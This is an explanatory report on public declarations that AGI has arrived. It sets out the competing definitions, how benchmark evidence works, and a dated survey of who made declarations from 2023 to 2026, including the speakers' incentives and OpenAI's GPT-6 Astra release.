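# Who declares that AGI has arrived, and what evidence the declarations rest on

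## What a declaration of AGI consists of, and the definitions it can use

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with broad abilities at about human level. Unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does one task, an AGI could write letters, keep accounts, follow an argument and learn an unfamiliar job. People disagree about how well it must perform, at which tasks and compared with which people, so they seldom mean quite the same thing by the term.

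*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. According to the same paper, Shane Legg, who co-wrote it, coined the term independently in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel's circle rallied around the term when most of the field thought talk of thinking machines was slightly mad. By September 2026, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the term had directed trillions of dollars in investment and its meaning had shifted.

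A declaration of AGI is a public statement that AGI already exists, not a forecast that it is near. Executives, researchers, investors and commentators have made such declarations since 2023, and others have denied each one.

### The five parts of a declaration

A declaration of AGI has a speaker, a system, a definition, evidence and a consequence. The speaker is whoever vouches for the declaration. The system is what the speaker says qualifies as AGI, ideally identified by model name, version and available tools. The definition is the standard the system has to meet, and the evidence is any result that bears on whether it does. The consequence is whatever changes if people accept the declaration, such as a share price, a contract or a regulator's duties, though there may be none.

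Suppose the head of an invented company, Tarn Software, announces that its assistant "is now AGI" because it beat office workers on nine tasks out of ten. The announcement has a speaker, evidence and, more or less, a system, but no definition of AGI. If a critic objects that the assistant cannot handle an angry customer, the company can reply that it never meant customers. The dispute can continue indefinitely, because no finding can count against an unstated standard. If the company adds that by AGI it means doing a median clerk's work, unsupervised, for a month, anyone with access to the assistant and some clerks can test the claim. The definition doesn't help outsiders if the company keeps the assistant private, because they have nothing to test.

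Even a stated definition can leave open the choices that decide whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds at least three such choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote a criterion, who profits if it is met, who certifies the result and who may revise the rule. A speaker's stake in the verdict usually becomes visible in the declaration's consequences. That stake does not make the verdict false, as Aguilera Briones grants, but it is a good reason to want someone else to do the measuring.

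### Four kinds of definition

**Economic.** OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". "Autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person at every step, and "outperform" means that matching human workers is not enough. Applying "most" requires a list of the work and a way to count it, by jobs, hours or wages, and the Charter has neither. It also doesn't mention price, so a system could outperform bookkeepers without replacing any of them if it cost fifty times their wage.

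Much paid work is physical, so the Charter's definition, read literally, requires robots. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, doubted that OpenAI meant this, since the company had shut its robotics division in 2021. They also objected that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear market value, and that a system produces economic value only once people use it, so a law or professional rule could keep a capable system from ever counting as AGI. OpenAI has also used other wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans" instead of the Charter's definition, and Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles that put less weight on AGI altogether.

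**Learning efficiency.** ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, thinks the economic standard measures the wrong thing. Its *ARC-AGI Series* argues that, with enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system good at almost any chosen task, so the system's score reflects the developer's effort more than the system's ability to handle something new. The foundation therefore looks at how a system learns, and its paper on the third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Both documents build on François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which proposes measuring how efficiently a system gains skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how hard the step to the new tasks was.

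*ARC-AGI-3* measures efficiency by counting the turns a player takes to solve an unfamiliar game on the first attempt, and compares that count with the number people take. Reasoning steps and tool calls inside the system do not count as turns. Money and electricity therefore don't affect the score, and a system that computes for an hour between turns scores the same as one that answers at once, if both take the same number of turns. A system that learns very well but has not yet learned anything useful would also meet the definition. Taken literally, "any skill a human can" would include physical skills such as juggling, but the tests use only a grid of coloured cells.

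**Cognitive profile.** *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It uses ten abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from statistical analysis of many different tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the score, and an AI that scores 100 per cent is AGI. Whether the ten should be combined into one number is disputed.

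The Charter never mentions learning from recent experience after training is over, or not making things up, which is one part of reliability. This standard includes the first under memory storage and the second under memory retrieval. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills, touch and the specialised know-how that employers pay for, and they say that the score does not directly predict automation. A system could score 100 per cent and still fall short of the Charter. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and that an educated adult is therefore a needlessly narrow target.

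Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also use ten faculties, but their list is partly different and includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Their protocol places a system somewhere in the human range on each faculty separately and gives no total score. They expect a serious weakness in any one faculty to keep a system from doing some real-world tasks that most people can do. The profile covers what a system can do rather than what it tends to do, so a willingness to take reckless risks would not lower it.

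**Levels of performance and breadth.** Morris and colleagues define levels of AGI rather than a single threshold. They grade a system by how well it performs and by whether it is narrow or general. A general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Name for a general system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Emerging AGI |
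| 2 | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent AGI |
| 3 | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Expert AGI |
| 4 | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Virtuoso AGI |
| 5 | Better than all humans | Artificial superintelligence |

"Levels of AGI" placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1 as of September 2023 and found that no general system had reached level 2. It matched the Charter's standard to level 4 and most other definitions of AGI to level 2. A speaker could therefore have cited the paper in 2023 to call a chatbot "AGI" and been right, but in a sense that few listeners would have guessed.

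The percentiles count only people who have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses Competent AGI as its definition of AGI but leaves out this restriction, describing it as median human level on most cognitive tasks. This sets a much lower bar for skills the median human never learned, such as calculus or Portuguese.

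The levels scheme doesn't require a system to have a body or to have been deployed, but the system must be able to learn new tasks and ask for help when it needs it. Morris and colleagues supply no list of tasks and no pass mark. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scheme in 2025 for giving breadth only two values. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out the five grades of generality they proposed instead.

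The choice among these standards can determine whether a system counts as AGI before any testing starts. Aguilera Briones checked a single claim of arrival against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and the claim met only a loose "beats people at many tasks" standard.

### How a test result becomes evidence

Most of the evidence in declarations comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. A score of 70 per cent means little without a human baseline, the measured score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring the baseline on a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the AI and answer in the same format. Including specialists in the sample raises the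 baseline, so an AI system that scores 70 per cent may no longer exceed it.

A model is tested inside a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, what it can remember from one step to the next and which tools it can use. Changing the harness can change the score even if the model stays the same. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model for a higher score in such cases to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, because that is what people use and its parts are getting harder to separate. But if a system has internet access during a quiz meant to test its memory of historical events, the quiz measures search instead and loses construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Leaked answers also undermine validity, so Burnell and colleagues want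 test items kept private and the results audited by an independent party.

They also warn that one system can give very different results on the same task from one attempt to the next, which an average score hides. A system that books the right flight nine times in ten scores well, but it fails too often to be a good travel agent.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Genewein and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that many benchmarks have become saturated in recent years. Saturation is evidence of progress on the tasks in the test, but it gives no information about other tasks or about where the next failure lies.

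### Necessary and sufficient tests

If a woman says she speaks fluent Italian but can't order a coffee in it, her claim is false. Ordering coffee is therefore a necessary test of fluency, but passing it doesn't prove her claim, because she may have memorised one line from a phrasebook. Writing a good novel in Italian without help would prove it, so that is a sufficient test, though most fluent speakers have never written a novel.

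Tests that any AGI must pass are fairly easy to find. Morris and colleagues write that to show a system is not AGI at some level, one need only identify tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Which tasks are fair depends on the definition. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Cooking requires a body, so failing at it doesn't rule out AGI under a definition that excludes physical tasks. Few humans could write the program, so a definition based on the median human wouldn't require that task either.

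Researchers have rejected at least two tests as sufficient evidence of AGI. Morris and colleagues discard Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, because language models already pass some versions and the game often shows how easily people are fooled. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on Chollet's benchmark in December 2024, Chollet wrote, in a passage quoted by the developer Simon Willison, that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI", and pointed to very easy tasks that o3 still failed.

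Morris and colleagues suggest a benchmark that keeps growing as testers add tasks, instead of a test that would be enough on its own to establish AGI. A system that passes the great majority of tasks, including new ones, can count as general for practical purposes, because the tasks it still fails will be too unusual to matter. They expect the right pass mark to be very high but below 100 per cent, because people are inconsistent too. This approach is sensible, and it makes declaring AGI a judgement about accumulated evidence that no single score could settle.

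### Statements that resemble a declaration

"AGI has been built" is a claim about the present, and someone can check it if the declaration has all five parts. "AGI is near" is a forecast that no test of today's systems can refute outright, and its date depends heavily on the wording. In the expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2047, but they gave the full automation of labour even odds only by 2116.

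"We are in the AGI era" is vaguer than either. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Someone can believe we are in an AGI era because of a particular model, a trend or the mood in the industry. The claim sets no standard for a model to meet, so a failed test of Astra would not disprove it.

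Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who holds that language models were already AGI in 2023, told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, which is a higher standard. Musser distinguishes a system's generality from its level of ability, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because existing models already are. Spectacular results in a single field can therefore be expected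 before AGI as well as after it.

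## Who has said that AGI is here, from 2023 to 2026

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft came close to declaring that AGI had arrived in March 2023. They had tried out an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and their paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* called it an early and still incomplete version of AGI. Because they called it incomplete, they were claiming only progress toward AGI. Several later speakers left out that qualification.

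### Declarations from 2023 to 2025

In late September 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that "AGI has been achieved internally" and took it back a few hours later. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, conceded that the announcement might have been a joke.

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude already had the most important parts of AGI. Agüera y Arcas works at Google, where Norvig, now a computer scientist at Stanford, used to direct research. They listed five kinds of generality: the models cover almost any topic people write about online, do many sorts of task, handle several media, converse in dozens of languages, and follow instructions for tasks that nobody trained them on. Their argument rests mostly on the fifth,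 that a user can describe a new task to a language model, with a few examples or none, and get a competent attempt at it.

The essay contains no scores and warns against relying on professional exams, because developers often tune models to the type of question asked. It also acknowledges that the models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. It compares them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although every later computer far outdid it. Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026, when he told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language."

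Vahid Kazemi, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, posted on X in December 2024 that "we have already achieved AGI" and that o1 made this even clearer. A few days earlier, OpenAI had fully released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Kazemi's standard was "better than most humans at most tasks", and he said that no system was yet better than every human at every task. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*, called the definition convenient and objected that no AI could yet compete with human workers in any general way.

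Kazemi gave no test result. *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024) reproduces a longer extract in which he answers people who say that language models only follow recipes. He replies that the whole scientific method is also a recipe, in which scientists observe, hypothesise and verify. That may be a fair answer to an objection about how the models work, but it doesn't show how well o1 did at most tasks. The next month, Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* that rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI had gone viral, and that Altman had told people to expect less.

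On 16 April 2025, when OpenAI presented its o3 model, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, "I think it is AGI, seriously." His short post, *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), does not define AGI. Cowen dismisses benchmarks and says of AGI, "I know it when I see it." As evidence, he invites readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. The answer depends on what each reader expected, so two people could ask the same questions and reach opposite conclusions.

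Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called Cowen's argument "half-assed". In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), Cowen wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast range of topics, though fairly simple questions could still trick it. He no longer insisted on the name, adding, "I don't mind if you don't want to call it AGI."

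Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI at work, was more guarded that week, saying he didn't know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI (quoted in Willison, 2025). He suggested the term "Jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable in others that it often takes an expert to find out where they can be trusted.

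The Tokyo company Integral AI announced "the world's first AGI-capable model" in a press release on 8 December 2025. It set its own standard for AGI: the system must teach itself new skills in unfamiliar fields without prepared data or human help, do so without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects, and use no more energy than a person learning the same skill. The company said that robots had learned new skills in real surroundings without supervision, but the release gives no energy figures for either the robots or a person. The term "AGI-capable" also leaves it unclear whether the model is AGI or might become it. The chief executive, Jad Tarifi, who used to work at Google, described the model as still in its infancy.

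### Declarations in 2026

Altman returned to the subject around the turn of the year, and his remarks are hard to reconcile. On the Big Technology Podcast, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he regretted that "we never defined" AGI, proposed that people agree it "kinda went whooshing by", and conceded, "okay, fine, we built AGIs". He wanted to move on to superintelligence, which he defined as a system that would do better as president of the United States, head of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person could, even one helped by AI.

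Altman then told Forbes, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it". He later explained that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Expects to Get What He Wants*. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said AGI felt "pretty close at this point" (Tech Newsday, *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*, 2026). Within a few months, he had described AGI as built, nearly built and still to come. He did not name a model or a test in any of these remarks.

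*2026*, an essay that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published in January of that year, declares, "AGI is here, now." It defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and argues that long-horizon agents, programs that pursue a goal for a long stretch and correct their own mistakes, have this ability. Its main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn, decides that titles are a poor guide to ability, and turns to conference talks on YouTube. It then checks which speakers have a real following on Twitter and which have recently posted less, which can mean that they are ready to leave their jobs. After 31 minutes it has one candidate and a draft email.

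The authors do not say whether this search took place or whether the candidate answered. They admit that agents still lose track and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach, and they estimate that today's agents can work reliably for about 30 minutes. They set no threshold for "figuring things out", so even a hundred failed searches would not refute their claim. *AGI is Here*, a forum post by a programmer, also uses coding agents as its main evidence, but applies four criteria. The programmer can delegate more to current models than to a junior engineer, and concedes that the declaration may be early.

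In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think it’s now. I think we’ve achieved AGI." *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang defined AGI in that interview as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. The transcript lines Lockwood copied out suggest that the figure came from Fridman, because Huang answered, "You said a billion, and you didn’t say forever." On that reading, an AI would qualify even if its company was worth a billion dollars for only a month. This test is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI as most people define it, because most capable adults never found such a company, and one lucky product could reach that value without its maker being good at much else.

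Huang then conceded that today's systems may not match human capability, according to TechSpot. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, contrasted that claim with recent research papers that conclude the opposite.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 prompted Brockman's "AGI era" remark, which Fried reported, and Huang's post three days later that "AGI has arrived". The research firm Forrester then made its own declaration in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, which applies criteria the firm had published in August 2025, more than a year before Astra's release. Forrester had defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to develop in four stages, with the first, "competent" AGI, arriving between 2026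 and 2030.

The analysts find tool-building fully present, because Astra wrote its own code libraries in the middle of an unfamiliar game. They say it barely passes on learning, since what it learns disappears when the session ends, and they call collaboration the "thin leg". The criteria are the weak point, because Forrester's general definition requires autonomy across domains, but its first stage, "competent AGI", requires only effective work in one specific domain under close supervision. A system could reach that stage without being autonomous or general. Morris and colleagues set a much higher bar for what they call "Competent AGI". The analysts also write that stage one came a year earlier than anybody had thought remotely possible, although their own forecast range began in 2026.

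| Date | Speaker | System | Standard for AGI | Evidence offered | Qualified or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Altman | Unnamed | None | None | Withdrawn within hours |
| Oct 2023 | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA, Claude | Five kinds of generality | Competence at tasks outside training | Many flaws granted; Agüera y Arcas repeated the claim in 2026 |
| Dec 2024 | Kazemi | o1 | Better than most humans at most tasks | None | Not better than any human at any task |
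| Apr 2025 | Cowen | o3 | "I know it when I see it" | His own use | Soon stopped insisting on the word |
| Dec 2025 | Integral AI | Its own unnamed model | Self-teaching, safety, energy use | Robot trials, no figures | "AGI-capable", in its infancy |
| Around the turn of 2026 | Altman, podcast | Unnamed | None | None | "Fuzzy period" in which people disagree |
| Jan 2026 | Sequoia Capital | Long-horizon agents | Ability to figure things out | A recruiting example | "Functional", not technical |
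| Early 2026 | Altman, Forbes | Unnamed | None | None | "Spiritual", not literal |
| Mar 2026 | Huang, podcast | Unnamed | Starting a billion-dollar company | A hypothetical company | May not match human capability |
| Sept 2026 | Brockman | Perhaps GPT-6 Astra | Left to users | The model's release | Personal belief |
| Sept 2026 | Huang, post on X | GPT-6 Astra | None | Size of the training run | Corrected the number of chips |
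| Sept 2026 | Forrester | GPT-6 Astra | Stage one of four | Astra's play in unfamiliar games | "Barely competent" |

### Laboratory leaders who avoid declaring

Anthropic's leaders prefer other terms to "AGI". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, speaks of "powerful AI" and a "country of geniuses in a data center". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, reports Amodei's warning that such AI may be the most serious threat to national security in a century, and says he envisions the brainpower of 50 million Nobel laureates in each cluster of computers. That standard is far above an educated adult or a median worker, so Amodei can say that powerful AI lies ahead without contradicting someone who uses a lower standard and says that AGI has arrived.

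His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, came nearer to a declaration in January 2026. She called AGI "a funny term" that had once been useful, and said that "by some definitions of that, we’ve already surpassed that". Her clearest example was coding, according to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). Coding is only one field, so whether human-level coding is evidence of AGI depends on how many fields the definition requires, and Amodei was arguing that such definitions had stopped being helpful.

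Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term AGI freely but denies that anyone has built it. "I don't think we are there yet," he said in New Delhi in February 2026. NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* lists three weaknesses he described. The first is the lack of continual learning, as most models are effectively frozen once training ends and don't adapt to new experience. He sets a demanding standard for AGI, requiring a system to have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

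Hassabis forecasts AGI rather than declaring it has arrived, and his forecasts are getting shorter. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take one at most, and by October he said two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, he has also proposed an "Einstein test", which a system would pass if it could arrive at general relativity from the physics known before Einstein published it. It would be hard to deny that a system that passed was AGI. But almost no human could pass, so failing the test would not refute a declaration that used an ordinary adult as its standard.

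### What the speakers can see, and what they stand to gain

Laboratory heads and their employees can use models that no outsider has tried and read unpublished test results. This gives them the best evidence of any group, though outsiders usually can't check it. They also have the most to gain from a declaration that AGI has arrived. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI was seeking money from Nvidia, Amazon and other backers at about the time Altman spoke to Forbes. Such companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so engineers also stand to gain, though less than the heads do.

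In his September post, Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting an earlier post in which he had said 300,000. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that 400,000 more are coming. As the supplier, Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, but that number is evidence of cost and effort, and a large training run can still produce a disappointing model. Marcus asked publicly whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly does, since laboratories will buy more chips if they think bigger training runs lead to AGI.

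The incentive didn't show in Nvidia's share price. Roytburg found that the shares fell 0.3 per cent after the March interview and 2 per cent on the first trading day after the September post, while CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15 per cent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that investors were responding to Astra by buying shares in the companies most closely tied to OpenAI, and that Nvidia had become too big to grow on such news. One day's share price is weak evidence about Huang's interest, because chip orders run over years.

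Venture capitalists see products and company accounts before the public does. Sequoia Capital also had ten people review a draft of its essay, including Noam Brown of OpenAI and Ben Mann of Anthropic. The firm profits when start-ups it partly owns become more valuable, and the essay urges founders to build agents and sell the agents' work. The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* describes a "charm offensive" by the firm's partners before and during a funding round for the AI chip company Etched. In the essay, Sequoia openly states, "We are investors," and disclaims any "moral authority" to propose a technical definition.

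Academics such as Cowen and Mollick mostly use the same products as everyone else, so readers can repeat their trials. They have little money but some reputation at stake, and a bold early declaration attracts attention. Agüera y Arcas is also a laboratory insider, since Google builds some of the models he praised. A group of academics made a related case in *Nature* in 2026. Forrester's analysts also relied on public results. Their post ends by offering clients the full report and a guidance session, which are easier to sell if AGI has just arrived than if it is years away.

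Only Integral AI, a small company, has full access to its model, and a little-known firm gains more from headlines than an established one does. In 2023 VERSES AI, another small company, asked for OpenAI's help, citing what it claimed was a route to AGI. Litigants can also have a stake in the claim. Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI, which OpenAI's licence to Microsoft excluded.

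People who deny that AGI has arrived also have interests. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, told Forbes, "I don’t think we are anywhere close to [AGI]", and "It’s not about Sam or me declaring it." OpenAI's contract with Microsoft has tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI, so Nadella had a commercial reason to resist an early date. He is still right that a declaration by him or Sam Altman wouldn't settle the matter. Marcus has criticised language models for years and has a public bet on what AI will be able to do. Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, who told Musser that today's models fall short, have long worked on AGI themselves. Goertzel finds that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own, and Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should not need the whole internet to learn. A laboratory also benefits from forecasting AGI in two or three years, because the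 forecast sustains excitement and gives funders a reason to continue.

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought sceptics were reluctant to say that AGI had arrived for four reasons: healthy doubt about the tests, commitment to a rival theory of intelligence, a wish to keep something special for human beings, and worry about what AGI would do to the economy. They accept much of the doubt about the tests. The other three reasons are guesses about the sceptics' motives, and a critic who wants human beings to be special may still have found a task that the models can't do.

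### How much an interest should count

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new system meets some agreed standard for AGI, and the company's chief executive then declares that it does. If the executive would say so nine times in ten when it was true and six times in ten when it was false, the listener should raise the estimate only to about 27 per cent. If the declaration came instead from an assessor with nothing at stake, who would say so nine times in ten when it was true but only once in ten when it was false, the estimate should rise to about 69 per cent. These figures are invented, but for any interested speaker, eagerness to declare AGI makes the declaration weaker evidence without making it evidence against the claim. Answering Marcus's question about Huang's incentive therefore doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI.

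A speaker's motives matter much less when other people can check the evidence. If Tarn Software, the invented company, published its tasks and the office workers' scores and let outsiders use its assistant, a competitor could repeat the comparison. Most people who have declared since 2023 that AGI is here offered no test that anyone could repeat, so listeners have to judge the speaker instead.

Counting declarations doesn't help much either, because several can rest on the same evidence. Brockman, Huang and Forrester's analysts all spoke about the same model within weeks of each other, and Forrester's analysts took their main evidence from a test that OpenAI had also publicised. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight, such as Altman's effort in January 2025 to quash a rumour that flattered his company.

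Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, which it did while he sat "babysitting it for three hours". He has a position to defend, because he co-wrote a 2023 analysis which argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI for decades. But the indicator he recommends, real interest rates (rates after inflation), is public and doesn't come from the people making the declarations. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real rates, so investors who expected AI to bring growth of 10 per cent would push those rates towards 10 per cent.

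Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. Halperin attributes some of the rise to spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little to it. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. But bond prices reflect how investors expect AI to affect growth, and a system could be as able as an educated adult for years before it changed the growth rate. Cowen expected such a delay when he declared o3 to be AGI. He wrote that people would take a long time to learn to use it properly, and that he didn't expect securities prices to move much.

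## OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

Greg Brockman made his "AGI era" remark at a closed press briefing on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Several headlines attributed the claim to the company. Brockman's wording was more careful than the headlines, and OpenAI's written announcement was more carefully worded than his remark.

### What Altman, Brockman and Huang said

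A few days before the launch, Sam Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast. But he also suggested it was "sort of" here, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The Guardian report excerpted in AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release* set this remark beside Brockman's. Both men accept that the term has no agreed meaning, though their remarks look odd together. Altman concluded that the term hardly matters, while Brockman felt free to give his own opinion.

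Brockman had already used the phrase "AGI era" in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He calls AGI "this blurry thing" and recalls that OpenAI once expected a single moment everyone would recognise. Near the end, the interviewer asks whether AI systems that work with fewer and fewer rules must eventually become uncontrollable. Brockman answers that "in some ways" the AGI era has begun. He thinks the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross "most people's AGI threshold", and argues that safety and security are becoming the bottleneck in development. Here "AGI era" meant a period in which control of the models had become urgent, whether or not Astra itself crossed the threshold.

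At the briefing, Brockman said that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces and that it would be reasonable for anyone to call Astra the first AGI, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). He expected people looking back in a couple of years to date the creation of AGI to about this time, adding, "I think it might be about this model." TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quotes his most direct statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He also told reporters that he would "leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves", according to a Washington Post account relayed in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

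Three days later, Huang posted "AGI has arrived" without any of these qualifications. According to The Free Press Journal, he pointed to how fast OpenAI's models had improved over the past four years, but fast improvement doesn't show what level a model has reached.

### Brockman's opinion and OpenAI's position

OpenAI's release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The post uses "AGI" only in the names of the ARC-AGI benchmarks. The omission was probably deliberate, because when Stratechery's interviewer remarked on how matter-of-fact the announcement was, Brockman replied that the team spends a lot of time thinking about how to present its work. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI isn't officially calling the model AGI.

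Some press reports went further than the statements they quoted. Franzen (2026) writes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, and Constantin writes that Brockman told reporters the model qualifies. In the published quotations, Brockman never says outright that Astra is AGI. He says "We're there" without naming a model, and he uses "might" when he mentions Astra.

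OpenAI officially announced only a new model and its scores, while its president, Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. But he was speaking at OpenAI's own briefing about its own product, so the company got the publicity of declaring AGI without having to defend the claim.

Of the five parts of a declaration, the speaker is therefore clear enough, as Brockman was speaking for himself from a company platform. The system is much less clear and could be Astra, an earlier model, the next one or everything OpenAI has built. Brockman also left the verdict to readers and users when hardly any of them could test the model. On the first day, OpenAI gave access only to a limited set of organisations, and paying subscribers had to wait for "the coming days".

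Brockman didn't choose a definition either, although OpenAI has two, the Charter's and "generally smarter than humans". He came closest to a criterion in the Stratechery interview, where he said the real question was whether a system behaves as a real AI would be expected to, learning from its user and adapting to what the user needs. The interviewer had suggested that AGI might require a language model that keeps learning after training. Brockman considered the mechanism a detail, and was impressed by how far models had come just by writing notes to themselves.

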